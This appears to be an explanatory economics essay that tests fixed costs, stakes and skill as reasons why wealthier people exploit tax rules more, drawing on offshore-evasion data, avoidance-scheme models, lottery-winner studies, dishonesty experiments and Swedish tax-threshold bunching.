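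Some evidence suggests that hiding money abroad had drawbacks beyond the bank's charges. Norway's amnesty did not require people to bring their assets home, but over five years they transferred about 60% of what they had disclosed into their Norwegian accounts. They seem to have had little use for a foreign account once it no longer saved them tax. The transfers don't show whether the drawbacks were the same size for everyone.

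The reply is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to test. If any reluctance to evade counts as a fixed cost, no pattern of adoption could contradict the theory. To be testable, the theory needs a fixed cost that can be measured independently, such as an adviser's fee or the hours a client spends on the arrangement.

The bank's minimum also comes from a fixed cost, but the bank bears it instead of the taxpayer. In the example, each client costs the bank $100,000 whatever he deposits, which keeps small clients out. Both explanations therefore predict the same evaders, but they differ on what would change who evades. If the barrier is the client's own set-up cost, cheaper shell companies and better guides to using them will bring in smaller evaders. If the barrier is the bank's risk, those things will change little, but doubling the bank's potential loss in the example raises its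 minimum from $10 million to $20 million.

### A minimum fee for avoidance

Avoidance schemes have sellers too, and their prices are easier to see. *Marketed tax avoidance* (Li, Gamannossi degl'Innocenti and Rablen, 2023) models the schemes that British promoters sell to contractors, agency workers and professionals. In a common version, an employer pays a worker's salary into an offshore trust, which lends the money to the worker. Loans are not taxable, and nobody expects the worker to repay this one. One such scheme charged 18% of the worker's gross income.

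The promoter has to set up a legal structure for each new client. After that, passing another pound through it costs almost nothing. The promoter therefore sets a minimum fee F, plus a price p for each pound of tax avoided, and the client pays whichever comes to more:

fee = the larger of F and p × A

where A is the tax avoided. The tax authority then challenges the scheme in court and wins with probability φ. If it wins, the client has to pay the tax after all and does not get the fee back, but there is no fine. Writing X for income after normal tax, the client chooses A to maximize

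φ × log(X − fee) + (1 − φ) × log(X − fee + A)

This is the same kind of gamble as tax evasion, with a fee in place of a fine. In interviews, British users of avoidance schemes reported minimum fees from £5,000 to £1 million. Li and colleagues fit the model to the British tax system and set φ at 15%. With these figures and a £5,000 minimum fee, someone who earns £30,000 owes about £5,640 in tax. The scheme would save her £640 after the fee if it survived and cost her £5,000 if it failed, so she stays out. Someone who earns £32,000 owes about £6,280. He would gain £1,280 or lose £5,000, and the gamble is just good enough for him to join.

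In the model, everyone above the cutoff income avoids as much tax as possible, and nobody below it uses the scheme. The promoter wants clients to put their whole income through the scheme, since the extra pounds cost nothing to handle, and sets the price low enough to make that worthwhile. Real promoters seem to behave this way, since they set minimum fees but no maximum, and the trust schemes normally take the whole salary.

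Whom a fee keeps out depends on its size. The £5,000 minimum puts the cutoff at about £31,000, slightly above the median British income of £28,418. That cutoff can explain why the lower half stays out, but not why people at the 99.99th percentile use schemes more than people at the 99th. A £1 million minimum puts the cutoff at about £2.9 million, which would separate the rich from the very rich. A fixed cost can explain why use keeps rising among the richest only if their schemes are much more expensive to set up than those sold to contractors.

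Li and colleagues also find that richer clients pay less for each pound of tax they avoid when tax rates are progressive. With their British figures, the formula gives a price of about 75p per pound at an income of £100,000 and 68p at £1 million. Both are much higher than 20p, which they say is the highest price anyone has reported. The model's prices are high because each client approaches only one promoter, who can then charge like a monopolist. Li and colleagues say that their conclusions depend on how the price moves, and that clients would still avoid as much tax as possible if it were lower.

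In the model, if the tax office wins more court cases, promoters cut their prices and most clients avoid as much tax as before. Only clients near the cutoff drop out, and they avoid the least tax. Li and colleagues suggest raising promoters' fixed costs instead, for instance by making them buy expensive permits. Alstadsæter and colleagues, writing about Swiss banks, also favor targeting the sellers.

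British officials report a shift towards mass-marketed schemes for people on middle incomes. A fall in set-up costs could explain this, since a promoter who has designed one trust can copy it cheaply. But this account includes no measurements of the cost before and after the shift, and a standard scheme also brings expert help, so hired skill could explain the shift too.

### Norwegians who stopped evading

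If fixed costs keep people from exploiting rules, someone with a lot of money and a reason to find a new exploit should pay those costs. The Norwegian amnesty created a group of such people. After 2008 the government signed agreements with tax havens to obtain bank information, and many evaders feared getting caught. Those who came forward paid the tax they owed but no penalty. The 2022 study followed 1,447 of them and compared them with other Norwegians of similar wealth, income and age.

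When these tax evaders confessed, their reported wealth rose by about 65%, their reported income by about 20% and their tax by about 30%, and the increases lasted. Before confessing, they had paid about 20% less tax than equally rich people with the same income from other sources, and afterwards they paid about 5% more.

These people could have turned to legal avoidance instead. They could have moved abroad or put their shares in a holding company, which postpones tax on dividends. They could also have bought houses or shares in unlisted companies, which Norway's wealth tax counts at only part of their market value. The researchers checked all four and found an increase only in holding companies, which only about one person in a hundred founded because of the disclosure.

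Setting up a company or buying a house has a fixed cost, so people with small hidden accounts might reasonably have decided that avoidance was not worthwhile. The researchers tested this by splitting people into five groups by the amount they disclosed. The median disclosure was about $0.5 million, but the largest tenth were above $5 million each. If fixed costs were the obstacle, avoidance should have risen most among the people who disclosed the most. They founded holding companies slightly more often, but still very rarely, and they appear to have put less into houses and unlisted shares than before. The wealthiest people in the study did not turn to avoidance either.

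The disclosers still had legal ways to avoid tax. Rich Norwegians use these methods more than others do, but many people at the very top don't, and the disclosers were no different from other people of the same wealth. Those who had used these methods least before confessing did not start using them afterwards.

So a fixed cost does not explain why these former evaders did not take up legal avoidance. The study provides less evidence about why they had started evading, because it begins when they stop. It also covers only the methods that the researchers could observe. People who choose to confess may be ready to settle their affairs, while those who never confessed might have switched to avoidance. The results hardly changed when the researchers reweighted their sample to match the wealth of the HSBC clients, who did not choose to be in the leak, but reweighting by wealth does not correct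 for differences in attitude.

### Lottery winners and the stock market

Lotteries are a better test of what money does, because chance decides who gets it. The best evidence concerns buying shares, which exploits no rule. But as with tax schemes, rich people are much more likely to buy shares than poor people. Economists often explain this gap in share ownership by the fixed cost of getting started, such as opening an account and learning how the market works.

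In *Windfall Gains and Stock Market Participation* (2021), Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues studied Swedish lottery winners using official records of their wealth. Among people who had owned no shares, a prize of $150,000 raised the chance of owning some by 12 percentage points. An earlier presentation of their research, *Windfall Gains and Financial Risk Taking* (2017), reports that most non-owners who won more than $300,000 still stayed out of the stock market. That second result rests on a few dozen people at most, because only 78 winners in the sample received so much and some of them already owned shares.

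On the researchers' assumptions, an investor with $300,000 would put 59% of it in shares and earn an extra four percentage points a year on that part, after allowing for risk. Staying out of the market therefore meant giving up about $7,000 a year, and a one-off cost of a few hundred dollars could not have discouraged such an investor from buying shares.

The researchers simulated the winners' behavior in a standard model of saving and investment that already included some entry costs. The model predicted an increase of about 25 percentage points, twice the real one. In the 2017 version, matching the real increase of 12 points required a median entry cost of about $300,000. The published abstract instead reports that the model predicts far too many new investors even when entry costs as much as $31,000. Either figure is much too large to be a bank's charges, so most of the "cost" must be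 something else.

Pessimism about returns may be one explanation. Someone who expects shares to do no better than a savings account gains nothing by buying them, even if buying is free. The published study lists this pessimism as a major reason why the model predicts too many entrants. In the 2017 results, the prize had a larger effect when shares had risen in the previous year (14 points) than when they had fallen (5 points), and a larger effect on people with a university education (22 points) than on those with only primary schooling (7 points). The effect was 30 points for people with high scores on cognitive tests and 4 points for those with low scores, but these figures come from fewer than 2,000 people, and the difference could be chance.

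The winners who already owned shares behaved differently from the users of a tax scheme in the fixed-cost model. A $150,000 prize reduced the share of their financial wealth in risky assets by about 9 percentage points. A likely reason is that future wages are a fairly safe asset that people cannot sell. Someone with small savings and a steady job can put most of those savings in shares, because she can live on her wages if the market falls. After a big win, her savings are larger compared with her wages, so she invests a smaller fraction of them in shares. The standard model predicts a slightly larger fall.

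*Windfall Gains and Stock Market Participation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a study in Taiwan, also found that windfalls bring people into the stock market, but its results are more favourable to the fixed-cost explanation. Every shop receipt in Taiwan carries a lottery number, so nearly every shopper takes part, not only people who like to gamble. Each million Taiwan dollars won, about US$35,000, raised the chance of owning shares by 0.76 percentage points, from an average of 17.5%. The effect was stronger for people with less wealth, which suggests that lack of money is a barrier for some.

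Even so, the effect is small. If it grew in proportion to the prize, winning $150,000 would raise share ownership in Taiwan by about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 in Sweden. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the Swedish figure covers only people who had owned no shares. The main Taiwanese estimate also covers only single people, and it shrinks by almost two-thirds when the researchers add couples.

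Cheng and colleagues also describe a Danish study by Andersen and Nielsen that comes closest to removing the entry cost. It followed people who inherited money after their parents died suddenly. Some inherited shares and so became investors without doing anything, yet most of these households sold the whole portfolio and kept the money in safe assets. An entry cost cannot explain why people who already own shares would sell them all.

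The lottery results suggest that giving someone a rich person's money would make them behave only partly like a rich person. A winner can pay any reasonable set-up cost, but her beliefs stay the same and her knowledge changes little. To open a hidden account, she would also need a banker willing to take her as a client.

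## Stakes: whether a larger gain alone leads to more exploitation

The cleanest test of the stakes explanation varies only the gain, using an exploit that costs nothing to set up and that anyone can manage. Economists and psychologists have run hundreds of such tests, many with dice or coins.

### Rolling a die in private

In the standard die-roll experiment, which Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi introduced in 2013, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives, say, that many dollars. Someone who rolls a 2 can gain four dollars by reporting a 6. The researcher can't tell whether any one person lied. But honest reports from a large group average about 3.5, so a clearly higher average means that some people lied.

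Nobody can catch a liar in this experiment, so a person who cared only about money would always report a 6, whether it paid six cents or sixty dollars. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 such studies, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 means that a group earned what honest people would earn and 1 means that everyone claimed the top prize, the average was 0.23, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the dollar version, that corresponds to average pay of about $4.09, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone claimed a 6.

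The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50 and had almost no effect on how much participants lied. Each extra dollar lowered the average lying score by 0.005 in comparisons between studies and raised it by 0.003 in comparisons within a study. At those rates, an extra $10 would move the average from 0.23 to 0.18 or to 0.26. Participants who reported many times in a row claimed less, so practice did not increase lying either.

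A fixed discomfort with lying doesn't easily explain this flat response. Suppose avoiding that discomfort is worth $1 to one person, $5 to another and $40 to a third. Raising the gain from $2 to $10 should then lead the second person to lie, and across thousands of people the share who lie should climb steadily as the gain rises. If it doesn't, the discomfort probably grows with the gain.

Looking like a liar is one discomfort that could grow this way. In new experiments by Abeler and colleagues, more than 1,600 people drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the researchers raised the true chance of winning from 10% to 60%, the share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because a claim to have won is less suspicious when most people win. Fewer people exaggerated when a computer recorded the draw and the researchers could check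 it. Many people also lie without claiming the highest payoff. In almost every group that rolled a die, more people reported a 5 than chance would predict, although a 6 would have paid more. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to seem honest.

### Experiments in which the payoff matters

Larger gains do lead to more lying in some settings. In a sender–receiver game, the sender knows how much each of two options pays and sends a message to the receiver, who chooses between them without knowing. The sender can write that option A pays the receiver more when it actually pays the sender more. *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* (Le Maux, Masclet and Necker, 2021) lists several experiments in which senders lied more as their own gain rose. But the two payments usually add up to a fixed sum, so these games also measure how people feel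 about taking money from a stranger.

Le Maux and his co-authors ran an experiment with 560 people in Rennes. Each participant clicked one of six boxes on a screen, saw a number from one to six, and reported it. They did this twenty times, and their pay depended on the number they reported. Some groups could earn 10 to 60 cents, others €1 to €6, and others €4 to €24. Participants lied about equally often at the two lower levels and much less often at the highest.

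Their model shows how this can happen. A person who sees the number m and considers reporting a higher number n, when every payoff is multiplied by x, lies if

U(xn) − U(xm) > k + V(xn) − β

The left side is the value of the extra money. On the right, k is a fixed discomfort with lying, V is a worry about reputation that grows with the amount claimed, and β is the share of other people she believes are lying. A higher β makes her feel better about lying. Suppose she values every euro equally, and her worry is equivalent to losing v euros for each euro she claims. If she saw a 3 and reports a 6, she gains 3x euros, and her worry is equivalent to losing 6vx euros. Larger payoffs then make her more likely to lie if v is below 0.5 and less likely if it is above. If v rises with the amount claimed, lying first becomes more common as payoffs grow, then less common. Le Maux and his co-authors cite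 a 2017 experiment by Balasubramanian and others that found this pattern.

In Rennes, the researchers could see each lie, which may have made people more careful when the sums were large. According to Le Maux and colleagues, a 2017 study by Kajackaite and Gneezy found that lying increased with the payoff once participants no longer had to worry about exposure. So larger payoffs may tempt people more even when average lying stays flat, because fear of exposure offsets the temptation. The average may also hide differences between people, since a study by Hilbig and Thielmann suggests that some people ignore the payoff, some lie more as it rises, and some lie less.

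The largest effect of stakes comes from a study in Kenya. In *Hitting Rock Bottom*, Alfonsi, Bauer and colleagues (2026) asked 5,664 adults to pick heads or tails in their minds and then showed them five coins on a tablet. Participants said which side they had picked and received 40 shillings for each coin that showed it. If three coins showed the same side, claiming that side paid 40 shillings more than claiming the other. The difference was 120 shillings for four matching coins and 200 for five. The 200 shillings was about one and a half times the average daily income per household member.

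Half of the participants should have picked the better side by chance, but 71% claimed it when the gain was 40 shillings, 80% when it was 120 and 86% when it was 200. If nobody lied to get less money, the share willing to cheat is twice the excess over half, so it rose from 42% to 71%. Participants could not control how the coins fell, so the comparison between gains is randomized. But an honest loser received 80 shillings when the gain was 40 and nothing when it was 200, so a larger gain also meant a lower payoff for losing honestly.

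Alfonsi and her co-authors suggest that earlier experiments missed this effect because most took place among students or online panels in richer countries. One of those experiments is *High stakes: A little more cheating, a lot less charity* (Rahwan, Hauser and colleagues, 2018). A day and a half's income matters a great deal to someone who earns very little, and when a gain matters that much, the effect of increasing it is easy to see.

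### Lost wallets

A very large field experiment found that people were more honest when there was more to steal. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), research assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 355 cities in 40 countries. They handed each wallet to an employee at the front desk, said they had found it on the street, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held money worth $13.45 at local prices.

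Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, some wallets held a larger sum, $94.15. Across those three countries, employees contacted the owner of 46% of the wallets without money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger.

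Cameras, bystanders and state laws on lost property made no meaningful difference, so fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation. More than 98% of the money came back in the wallets that the team collected, so finders were not returning wallets and keeping the cash. When the researchers left out the key, which was valuable only to the owner, the reporting rate fell by 9.2 percentage points, so concern for the owner played a part. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and colleagues think this feeling outweighs the extra temptation.

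Most people do not expect this. In one survey, 299 Americans predicted that reporting would fall from 73% for an empty wallet to 55% for the fullest, and 279 leading economists predicted a small drop. People evidently find it easy to believe that larger gains corrupt, which is a reason to ask for evidence when this idea is used to explain the wealth gradient.

The result doesn't carry over directly to taxes. Hiding income may feel much less like stealing than keeping a wallet does, because the money comes from a government instead of a named owner who would miss it. More money in the wallet also meant a larger loss for its owner, so the experiment didn't vary the finder's gain alone.

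*Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* (2023), by Yang and others, reports an experiment in China that repeated the original but counted recovered wallets as well as emails. Judged by recovered wallets, people in China were much more honest than the original study had suggested, although they sent emails about as often as before. This is a serious objection to ranking countries by their emails, but it matters less for the effect of money, because Cohn and his co-authors compared wallets within the same country by the same measure.

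### How far to trust these experiments

In recent years, research on dishonesty has faced allegations of faked data, and several papers have been retracted. There are also statistical reasons for doubt. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments, including die rolls, coin flips and sender–receiver games. It found signs of publication bias, the tendency of striking results to be published more often than dull ones, in almost every measure of dishonesty.

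Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, extracted 286 test results from 99 of the articles in that collection. Two-thirds were statistically significant. Bartoš estimates that only about 38% of the significant results would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly, based on how they cluster just past the usual cutoff. Of the 61 articles with more than one result, 11 had results too uniform to be plausible. One person did all the coding, but the conclusions hold even if a quarter of the results are replaced with simulated results from sound studies.

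Gerlach and his co-authors estimated that 52% of people lie in die-roll tasks but only 30% in coin-flip tasks. Another criticism, made by Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, concerns what such averages mean. One article had offered people in 16 countries a Lindt chocolate for reporting the right side of a coin, in three variants, and the meta-analysis counted it as 48 separate studies. Few people lie for a chocolate they may not want, and counting the article once would raise the coin-flip figure from 30% to 35%. The bloggers also noted that in some die-roll studies with "100% liars", only about four people would have been expected to roll the lowest result. Gerlach's team corrected some errors and still found a gap, of 50% to 30%, but agreed that only controlled experiments could explain it.

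The same problem could affect the finding that payoffs hardly matter. Studies with generous payoffs may have recruited different people from studies with small ones, so comparing studies mixes the effect of payoffs with differences between participants. Comparisons within studies are therefore more informative, and they show an effect almost as small. Abeler's pool also includes the chocolate article, but every participant there counts equally, and the article supplies only about 3% of them.

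Publication bias is also an unlikely source of a flat response, because journals prefer striking results and would therefore favor studies in which money changed behavior. The basic finding that people forgo money they could gain by lying does not depend on any marginally significant test. It appears in hundreds of groups, and the pool includes the original data from 54 of the 90 studies. The evidence is much weaker for claims that rest on a single modest experiment, such as the hump or the drop in lying at the highest payoffs in Rennes. The Kenyan result is more solid, since the team registered its analysis of the payoffs in advance and the effect is very large for so big a sample. It also means that the response is not flat everywhere.

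### Giving people money, or taking it away

All these experiments vary the size of a prize, but the wealth gradient concerns differences in how much people already have. A windfall changes a person's wealth without changing what they know.

Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, matched Swedish lottery players to the national register of convictions. In raw data, Swedish men in the poorest tenth by income are 20 times as likely to go to prison as men in the richest tenth, and in the United States the ratio is 60. If money itself caused this, lottery winners should commit fewer crimes. But a $100,000 prize raised the chance of a conviction within seven years by 0.19 percentage points, from an average of 3.77%, and the difference could easily be chance. The data rule out a fall of more than 0.11 points. Winners were also no less likely to become suspects,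 so better lawyers do not explain the result. Results from American tax and prison records were similar.

A rise in crime would matter more for the stakes explanation than a fall, and the study cannot rule out a modest rise. If the margin of error is about the same on both sides, an increase of up to half a percentage point is possible. The register covers traffic, drug and violent crimes as well as crimes for gain, and it lists only people who were caught, so few offshore evaders would appear in it. The study does show that a large sum of money does not noticeably change how willing people are to break the law in general.

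In the laboratory study *The Effects of Income Windfalls on Labor Supply and Tax Compliance* (Fonseca and Rahimi, 2022), participants earned money by working at a task, some also received a windfall, and all decided how much income to report for tax. The windfall hardly affected how honestly they reported their earnings. When the windfall itself was taxable, people who received larger ones complied more, so a larger amount at stake went with less evasion. This is what we would expect if people are willing to hide a fixed sum rather than a fixed fraction of their income, as with constant absolute risk aversion in the earlier model.

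Losing money may have a stronger effect than winning it. The Kenyan team had scheduled its interviews at random, and half happened to fall before the Covid-19 pandemic and half during it, when median income in the sample fell by 51%. The table gives the estimated share of participants who were willing to cheat.

| Gain from cheating | Before the crisis | During the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 40 shillings | 29% | 55% |
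| 120 shillings | 45% | 75% |
| 200 shillings | 56% | 86% |

The crisis raised cheating about as much as multiplying the gain by five. Cheating rose by 38 percentage points in cities, where incomes fell most, and by 19 in the countryside. Poorer participants cheated more than richer ones both before and during the crisis. Need probably doesn't explain all of the increase, because cheating kept rising through the crisis and passed 90% by the end. Alfonsi and colleagues suspect that people grew less ashamed of cheating as they saw others do it, but they did not measure those beliefs.

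Ordinary hard times seem to affect cheating much less. Boonmanunt, Kajackaite and Meier (2020), in *Poverty negates the impact of social norms on cheating*, studied 568 farmers in Thailand and found about as much cheating in the lean season as after the harvest. A study of 109 farmers in Guatemala and the Kenyan team's pre-pandemic work with its own farmers found the same. Farmers know that the lean season is coming and can prepare for it.

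These results make it hard to explain the wealth gradient by stakes. A given sum is worth less to a rich person, so the rich should cheat less for the same prize, as they did in Kenya. In tax, the prize grows with wealth, which should make the rich cheat more. If people value gains in proportion to their wealth, the two effects cancel, and larger stakes alone leave the share hidden unchanged, as in the earlier result.

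Richer people may also look more honest only because they need the money less. To separate honesty from need, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2017) put envelopes addressed to somebody else through the doors of rich and poor households in a Dutch city, as if they had been misdelivered. Some visibly contained cash. Others contained a bank transfer card that only the addressee could use, so households gained nothing by keeping it. The rich households returned more envelopes. But after allowing for the financial pressure on poor households and the greater value of money to them, the researchers found no difference between rich and poor in concern for others. The experiment doesn't support the idea that the rich are naturally greedier or more honest.

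### What a small lie leaves out

Reporting a die roll of 6 instead of 2 takes no knowledge, preparation or help, and in Kenya, cheating hardly varied with education or scores on cognitive tests. This makes die-roll experiments good tests of stakes, but it limits them as evidence about the rich, because moving a company's profits into a partnership abroad takes expert help and years of careful paperwork. Nobody has also run a die-roll experiment with stakes as large as those the rich can face. The top prize in the pooled experiments was $50, while a household that hides $20 million abroad can save hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

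A larger gain could still matter for complicated exploits by making people try harder. Someone who would not spend a weekend reading the tax code to save $500 might do it to save $500,000. Whether the reading helps depends on that person's skill.

Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments on how pay affects performance in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999). Most often, higher pay did not change average performance. It tended to help in tasks where extra effort improves results, such as remembering things or doing dull clerical work. They compare effort to labor and skill to capital, since participants can work harder as soon as the pay goes up but can add little to their skill in an hour.

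Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested the idea with much larger sums in *Cognitive Biases* (2023). They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people commonly get wrong, including puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Some students could earn more than a month's income for a correct answer. Those students spent about 40% longer than students with little or nothing to gain, but did only slightly better or no better at all, because most did not know what to do differently.

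Larger rewards may improve performance less than published studies suggest. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics experiments on grades, games, blood donation and paid work. After correcting for publication bias, they found that financial incentives had about zero effect on performance in field experiments. In laboratory experiments the correlation was 0.07, so incentives accounted for about half a percent of the variation in performance. Rewards may distract people or spoil their enjoyment of a task, which would offset some of the extra effort.

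This research concerns people who have to rely on their own abilities, but a taxpayer with a lot to save can hire an expert. If she stands to save $400,000 a year, she could study foreign trusts for a month and still get them wrong, or pay a lawyer $50,000 to get them right.

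## Skill: ability, knowledge and hired expertise

Suppose a city caps rent increases for sitting tenants but lets landlords set any rent for a new tenancy. A landlord can get round the cap by making her tenant sign a new lease every year. Skill could lead her to this in three ways. She might have the general ability to work it out herself from the ordinance, she might know it just because another landlord told her, or she might have the money to hire a lawyer who suggests it.

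If richer people exploit rules more because they have more ability, those who lose their fortunes should stay good at it. If the reason is knowledge, exploits should spread between neighbours and colleagues, including poor ones. If the reason is hired expertise, the rich have more skill because they can pay for it.

### Test scores and the Swedish wealth tax

Seim's study of the Swedish wealth tax isolates ability by comparing people with about the same wealth.

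From 2002 to 2006, Sweden taxed a single person's net wealth above SEK 1.5 million (about $230,000) at 1.5% a year. Two single men with SEK 1.7 million each would both owe SEK 3,000 a year (about $460), and each could avoid all of it by leaving SEK 200,000 off his return. They would file the same form and face the same penalties. If men with higher test scores cheated more often in this position, larger stakes cannot be the reason.

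Cheating was simple. The tax agency sent out forms already filled in with figures from people's banks. Taxpayers had to add assets the banks did not know about, such as boats and foreign shares, and could subtract debts the banks did not know about. A man whose bank figures put him above the threshold could get below it by inventing a loan from his brother.

Seim had about 58 million yearly records for 1999 to 2006. The bank figures show almost no clustering at the threshold, but the figures that taxpayers submitted show a spike just below it. The spike moved as soon as the government moved the threshold. People who were really saving less would have taken years to adjust, so Seim attributes the spike to evasion. Some of it may be innocent, because a taxpayer whose real debts put them far below the threshold could stop listing debts once they were under it and still owe nothing.

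The measure of ability comes from Swedish army enlistment tests of logical, verbal, spatial and technical skill. About 90% of men born between 1951 and 1979 enlisted and took them, usually at 18. This was before they could have made much money, so later wealth cannot have raised their scores.

To measure bunching, Seim counted households in bands SEK 5,000 wide and fitted a smooth curve through the counts away from the threshold. An estimate of 1 means there were as many extra households just below the threshold as he would normally expect in one band. For 2002 to 2006, the estimate was 1.1 for men with above-average scores and 0.42 for men with below-average scores. The top quarter of scorers bunched almost four times as much as the bottom quarter. Scores were still linked to bunching, though less strongly, after Seim controlled for wealth, earnings and education.

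The size of these estimates depends partly on an assumption about missing wealth figures. The records often lack final figures for people who ended up below the threshold. For the comparison by ability, Seim assumed that the missing figures followed the same pattern as the recorded ones. In the whole population, this assumption raises the bunching estimate from 0.53 to 1.25.

The median buncher reduced his reported wealth by SEK 220,000 and saved SEK 3,300 a year, about $500. With so little to gain, men with lower scores could easily ignore the tax, as Seim's model predicts.

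Seim tested two other explanations. If cleverer men were better at hiding evasion, they should have paid smaller fines for the same amount of it, but their fines were no lower. He also matched the test scores to a survey to see whether cleverer men were more willing to take risks or more patient, and found no significant link with either.

Seim warns that the results need caution because the sample is small. Only 153 people had both a survey answer and a test score. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.16 to be statistically significant, so a modest link could easily go undetected. Other research that he cites finds that people with higher ability are less averse to risk, and in the gambling model of evasion, people who are less averse to risk hide more. A difference in attitudes to risk could therefore still be the explanation.

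The published version, *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Seim, 2017), gives ability much less prominence. It attributes around a third of the response to people who under-reported their assets, and its abstract does not mention ability. According to *The Ability Gradient in Tax Responsiveness* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2020), the 2017 version still found that men above the median score bunched more than those below it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The nearly threefold gap in the 2012 version is therefore weak evidence on its own.

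### The same test scores and the income tax

Bastani and Waldenström found a firmer link between ability and bunching at a threshold in the Swedish income tax, above which the marginal rate rises by about 20 percentage points. They compared the enlistment scores of men born between 1951 and 1975 with the men's incomes from 2012 to 2016. Few Swedes use a professional to prepare their tax returns, so the results mostly concern people's own skill.

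The table shows how much men bunched at the threshold. An estimate of 1 again means there were as many extra people as one band would normally contain, but these bands are SEK 1,000 (about €100) wide.

| Group | Lowest tenth by ability | Fifth tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1.07 | 1.48 | 2.70 |
| Wage earners | −0.03 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Self-employed | 7.69 | 6.72 | 9.26 |

Among all men, bunching rises almost steadily from one tenth of ability to the next, but the amounts of money are modest. Under the standard method for interpreting bunching, the most able tenth reduced their taxable income by about SEK 2,700 on average and the least able tenth by about SEK 1,100.

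Opportunity mattered far more than ability. Self-employed people control much of the income they declare, and self-employed men in the lowest tenth by ability bunched twelve times as much as wage earners in the highest tenth. More able men are also more likely to be self-employed. A rough calculation from the table suggests that this accounts for about half of the difference in bunching between the top and bottom tenths of all men, and that the other half is between more and less able men in the same type of work.

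Among self-employed men, ability was strongly linked to bunching for those who owned a company but had no link to it for those who ran an unincorporated business. The second group bunched even more overall. A company owner can pay himself in dividends, which Sweden usually taxes less than salary, but choosing the right mix takes some understanding of the tax system. Ability seems to help most when the method is complicated.

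Not all of this is rule exploitation. Men with high scores who earned exactly the threshold amount also tended to have shorter contracted hours, and working less because extra pay is taxed more is an ordinary response to a tax.

Women did not take the enlistment tests, so Bastani and Waldenström repeated the analysis with school grades. Men with better grades bunched more, but women with better grades did not, whether employed or self-employed. If cleverness alone were enough to make people bunch, the pattern should appear in both sexes. Grades also reflect effort at school, but that would not explain the difference.

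### Are the very rich cleverer?

Ability can explain the wealth gradient only if abler people exploit rules more and ability rises with wealth. Offshore evasion rises most steeply within the richest 1%, so ability would have to rise with wealth within that group too.

Among Sweden's top earners, higher pay may not reflect greater cognitive ability. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 men with their cognitive test scores from military enlistment. Scores rose with pay for most of the workforce but levelled off above about €60,000 a year (Linköping University, 2023). Men above that wage scored about one standard deviation higher than average, a level that roughly one man in six reaches. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned about twice as much as the next 2%.

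Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found a different pattern in Finland and Norway. They used records on more than 350,000 men in each country, according to the abstract reprinted in *IQ matters more at the very top* (Cowen 2024), a post on Marginal Revolution. Men in the top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher in ability than median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%. The post also reports that scores rose fastest at the very top, where men with the lowest scores were almost absent. Terviö's *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* describes a similar curve for Finnish men's earnings at ages 35 to 45. Average ability barely changes until about the 40th percentile, then climbs more and more steeply.

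In all the studies, the highest earners score about one standard deviation above the middle, but the results differ on whether scores are still rising at the top. Chance is less likely to have distorted the Finnish and Norwegian results, which cover about 3,500 men in each country's top 1%, compared with about 590 in Sweden. The pattern could also differ between countries. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where one of the Swedish study's authors works, notes that the study covers only men, one country and cognitive skills, and leaves open whether other abilities matter more.

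Even if the Finnish and Norwegian pattern holds everywhere, ability differs too little among the rich to explain the rise in offshore evasion. The share of households with a hidden HSBC account rose thirteenfold between the 99th percentile of wealth and the top 0.01%. In Seim's 2012 comparison, the abler half of the population scored about 1.6 standard deviations higher on tests than the other half and bunched 2.6 times as much. If each 1.6 standard deviations multiplied exploitation by 2.6, a thirteenfold rise would need a difference in ability of more than four standard deviations between those two wealth groups, but the median earner and the top 1% differ by only one standard deviation.

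This calculation is crude, since inventing a loan differs from opening a Swiss account, and the studies rank men by pay instead of wealth. But Seim's published version and the income-tax figures imply that ability has a weaker effect, which would make the required gap even larger. Ability may help explain why people near the top exploit rules more than people in the middle, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between a household with $2 million and one with $50 million.

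### Knowing that an exploit exists

A skilled taxpayer can still miss an exploit because they have never heard of it. Alstadsæter and Jacob propose in *Who Participates in Tax Avoidance?* (2013) that people avoid tax legally only if they have an incentive, meaning the saving exceeds the cost; access, such as owning a company that can pay dividends; and awareness of the rules and the opportunity.

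Their test uses a Swedish reform. In 2006, to encourage entrepreneurs, the government cut the tax on dividends paid by closely held companies to their active owners from 30% to 20%, up to a limit that it also raised. Dividends from large listed companies were still taxed at 30%, so an investor could put his listed shares into a company of his own and receive the dividends through it. On SEK 100,000 of dividends, this could save up to SEK 10,000 a year before costs. Other people set up companies with little or no real business and turned part of their pay into dividends, or kept an empty company to collect unused allowances for later.

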